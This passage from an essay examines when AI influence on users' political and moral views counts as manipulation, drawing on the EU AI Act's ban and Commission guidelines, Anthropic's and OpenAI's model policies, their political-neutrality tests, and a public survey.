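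This argument is convincing for what an assistant says unprompted. It is less convincing when someone uses AI to write their own political speech, because restricting the text then restricts the speaker. It also does little to justify looser rules for advertisers, since their brochures are easy to check and few people would defend a right to mislead. The case for stricter rules is weaker for campaigns, because a ban on one-sided leaflets would forbid most of what they do, including the kind of leadership that got lead removed from petrol.

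### What authorises a school?

Schools set out to form children's values and do so for years, so a company might prefer to compare itself with them, but schools have an authority to do this. Young children cannot decide what to learn, so somebody has to decide for them, and parents and elected governments can be held accountable for the result. Parents can complain to the head teacher, inspectors can visit, and voters can replace the minister who approved the curriculum. Earlier schooling partly shaped these voters' opinions, as the hard case of democratic education showed, but they at least have a public procedure for changing what the next generation learns.

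No AI developer has comparable authority over its users. Most users are adults who wanted help with a letter or a spreadsheet, and they did not ask for moral education by accepting the terms of service. No one elected the staff who decide how the assistant should behave. A school can delegate some of its authority by buying a tutoring system to teach mathematics, but that would not authorise the system to make pupils keener on free trade.

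An AI company that lacks a school's authority to shape people's values may still be entitled to influence them. A newspaper has no such authority and does not need it, because its readers can see what they are buying and can stop. But the company has to defend its influence as a newspaper would, by arguing that its users can recognise its slant and easily go elsewhere, rather than by comparing itself to a school.

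### The baseline in European law

Lawmakers have had to choose a baseline even though philosophers still disagree about it. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour, "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

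Those words describe a counterfactual baseline, but the ban also includes several other conditions, and a system breaks the law only if it meets all of them.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | What the authorities have to examine |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The means of influence |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | How well people could have decided if informed |
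| They take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | What they would have done without the technique |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The interests of those people or others |

Combining the conditions avoids some of the trouble that each causes alone. "Otherwise" refers to what users would have decided without the technique, not without the whole AI system, so a company does not break the law merely because its users would have wanted something else without its product. The harm condition helps with cases like Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge off her couch. The European Commission concludes that the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because significant harm is unlikely. A wellbeing chatbot that pushed people to exercise without rest or water could break the ban even if its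 maker never intended that.

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from *lawful persuasion*. A persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but is open about the aim, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people judge it for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and leads people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". Consent can make a difference, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques on users who have freely agreed to them. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a company that complies with laws such as data protection rules is more likely to be engaging in lawful persuasion.

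The guidelines' phrase about being fully aware introduces a baseline that is not in the Article. It asks for a comparison with what people would decide if they knew about the influence, which is close to Colburn's test of hidden causes, while the Article's comparison is with what they would decide without the influence. The two comparisons can give different results. The pre-ticked boxes on the seriously ill patients' forms changed many decisions by the Article's comparison but hardly any by the guidelines', because nearly all the patients kept their choice after learning about the boxes.

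Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect the average member of the group it targets, though they may look at particular people if the manipulation is highly personalised. This standard comes from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges have to use their own judgement in applying it, because it is not a statistical average. The law's standard is thus a sensible person brought up in a particular society, rather than someone whom nobody has influenced. If ten years of using AI assistants made everybody more trusting, a court would have to decide whether "reasonably observant" still meant what it used to.

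The AI Act is more lenient than the consumer law that governs ordinary shops in one respect, because only the AI Act has a threshold of significant harm. AI companies that sell to consumers must also follow consumer law's stricter rule. The AI Act's threshold matters more for political persuasion outside commerce, which consumer law does not cover.

The AI Act's wording on manipulation did not change in 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) reviewed the banned practices in May. Most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to amend the list of banned practices, largely because they had no experience of enforcing it. The report gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the enforcement rules would start to apply. Addictive design and AI companions were listed as issues to watch.

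In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The same review considered a proposal to ban AI-generated personas used for political messaging, and found that such personas did not appear to meet the threshold. This suggests that the law has little to do with gradual political influence. An honest assistant that raised support for a policy from 44% to 50% would not meet even the condition on techniques. If a dishonest one did so, authorities would still have to show significant harm, which the guidelines describe mainly as physical, psychological, financial or economic. Wider harm to society can add to these, but a changed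 majority is not obviously a harm of any of those kinds.

### What the companies count as neutral

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and accurate appeals to emotion. Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset on finding out. This resembles Dowding and Oprea's disclosure test and shares its weaknesses. Anthropic also accepts the argument from scale, warning that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

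OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revises often. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models not to steer users to pursue an agenda of their own, and counted selective emphasis as a way of steering. By default, the models were to take an objective point of view and give most attention to perspectives with substantial support or clear reasoning. The "substantial support" criterion makes current opinion part of the baseline, so a view that schools and newspapers have made popular gets more attention than one they have ignored, unless the neglected view is well argued.

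OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to measure whether their models are politically neutral. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with various political slants. OpenAI counted an answer as neutral if it avoided faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's slant. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, used pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health policy. Anthropic counted a model as neutral if it handled both requests with equal depth and willingness.

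In both cases, the company's staff defined neutrality and chose the topics, mostly from American politics, and one of the company's models did the main grading. Anthropic also checked its results with other graders, including an OpenAI model, and published its method so that outsiders could repeat the test. These steps make grading mistakes easier to find, but they don't settle whether equal treatment of two American parties is the right thing to measure. If both parties favour a policy that most economists reject, a model could repeat their shared view and still score perfectly. The tests also measure only what a model writes, not whether its users' opinions change.

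### What people ask for

Perhaps the public should decide what neutral means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to an earlier survey, which asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. The most widely rejected trait was trying to influence users, which 18% opposed and only 12 people wanted.

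The figure includes people who complained about biased AI as well as those who objected to persuasion. Nobody asked respondents about this directly, so the other 82% may not have thought of it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report only moderate agreement between the two people who independently classified a sample of the answers.

Some respondents wanted to be left to make their own decisions. Others wanted AI to be impartial, but they disagreed about which way it was biased. One rejected a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another a "woke/liberal" one. Both could support a company's policy of neutrality, but almost any answer the AI gave about immigration would then lose the support of one of them.

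The survey also doesn't show that people want a stricter standard for AI than for anyone else. Its questions were only about AI, and many respondents might have been just as strict about advertisers.
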